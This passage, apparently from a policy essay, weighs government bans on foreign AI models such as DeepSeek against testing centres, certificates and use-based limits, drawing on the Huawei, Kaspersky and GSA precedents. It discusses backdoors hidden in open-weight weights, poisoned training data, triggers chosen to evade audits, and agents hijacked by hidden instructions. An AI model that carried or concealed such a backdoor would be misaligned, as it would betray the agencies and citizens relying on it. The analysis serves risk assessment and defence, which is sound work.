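In an earlier example, a clean scan lowered the suspicion of a backdoor from 1% to 0.12%, which would justify keeping the model. But if the scanner could detect only half of the kinds of backdoor the agency worried about, a clean scan would lower the suspicion only to about 0.6%, and the agency should still switch. The scanner would have to cover more than about nine in ten of those kinds for a clean scan to change the decision. If the same model answered questions about library opening hours and L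 were $1 million, no level of suspicion would justify the expense of switching.

The argument applies, however, to every model whose training the buyer hasn't seen, including American ones. It doesn't justify singling out DeepSeek without a further reason to think that p is higher for a Chinese developer. That reason is political, since Chinese law gives the state considerable power over companies and the Chinese and American governments are rivals. This is a legitimate consideration, but an audit can neither support nor refute it. Officials should present it as a judgement about a government and not suggest that the software contains something harmful.

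Supporters also argue that removal becomes more expensive with time, as it did with Huawei. Suppose removing a model costs $1 million today and $4 million in two years. Ignoring any harm in the meantime, waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of having to remove the model later is below 25%. The argument for acting early therefore depends on how likely a later ban is, and a government can make a ban more likely by announcing that it is considering one.

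### Why origin is a poor guide

The firmware cases give reasons to doubt a rule based on nationality. BLU and Juniper were American companies, and the brands whose phones and tablets carried Triada and Keenadu were apparently not the source of the implants. Likewise, a model's developer is only one of the parties that could have planted a backdoor in it.

An official designation as a security risk doesn't reliably indicate hidden behaviour. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using technology from Anthropic, an American developer, and that the Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk by 5 March. The dispute was about the limits Anthropic placed on military use of its models, not about anything hidden in them.

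Origin matters when the supplier keeps some control over the product after release. A government that can give orders to the company behind an antivirus program or a hosted model can use that power at any time, against a single customer, and leave little trace. With an open-weight model, the government has to tamper with the weights before release, and everyone can keep and examine the resulting file. It also has to choose a trigger that fits its targets without knowing who will download the model. Such an attack is possible, but it is less flexible and riskier for the attacker.

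The strongest reason in the DeepSeek order does not apply to a model that runs locally. A ban on local copies has to be justified by what a backdoor could do through the model's answers or an agent's tools, and there is much less public evidence for that risk.

A broad ban may also make models harder to trace, because a supplier that truthfully lists DeepSeek in its bill of materials loses the contract, while one that calls the same model "proprietary" may keep it. Distilled models are easy to hide this way, since comparing weights won't reveal the connection. The government can punish false statements only if it discovers them, so the ban does the most harm to suppliers who keep honest records.

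### Testing centres, certificates and limits by use

Britain tried a testing centre and a partial limit before banning Huawei from its 5G networks. In January 2020 it kept Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of its phone networks and capped the company's share of the rest at 35%. That July, after US sanctions cut Huawei off from chips it relied on, the National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for Huawei's future products. The government told operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027, and estimated that its decisions that year would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. The testing centre had depended on Huawei's cooperation and on products that changed little from year to year. The US banned Kaspersky software in 2024 even though the company had opened centres where officials could read its source code.

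A testing centre for open-weight models would need less help from the developer, since it could download the weights and test them itself. It would still need the training data to look for poisoned documents. Its tests could measure known weaknesses, such as how easily hidden instructions hijack an agent, and the results would help buyers who can't afford to run a large model themselves.

Certification would suit downloaded weights in one respect. A certificate could name the exact file by its hash and would stay valid as long as the file was unchanged, whereas a hosted model can change overnight. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the federal government's purchasing, addressed this in a new contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Contractors must report within seven days any change that makes a language model materially more biased, less safe or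 less accurate. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may also run its own automated tests and suspend a model at any time. A certificate could confirm that the files contain no executable code and that the model passed specified tests. Many buyers would probably also take it to mean that the model has no hidden trigger, which it couldn't confirm.

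Under the GSA clause, main contractors needn't apply the foreign-control requirements to fully open models, whose developers publish the design, weights, code and training data. They must apply them to models that are only open-weight, such as DeepSeek's. The distinction is sensible because auditors can at least search published training data.

Limits based on use are the most precise alternative. Section 889 already includes one, an exemption for equipment that can't route users' traffic or read its contents. In comments on GSA's draft, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view because it sells chips to run models from any country, but the principle fits the evidence on hosted services well. The final clause moved toward this principle by binding subcontractors only if they handle government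 data.

Because model weights can contain a backdoor, a limit by use would have to consider what the model's output can affect as well as what data it handles. A model that writes code for a government payment system may never process a citizen's record, yet a flaw in that code could expose millions of records. An agency could let an untrusted model summarise published documents on an isolated machine, require a programmer to review any code it writes, and avoid using it in agents that can send messages or change records.

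Rules that depend on how a model is used are harder to enforce than a list of banned companies. An official checking for a banned product only has to find its name, but under a use-based rule someone has to notice when the use changes and assess the model again. For example, an agency may approve a model for summaries, and a year later someone may connect it to the email system because it has worked well.
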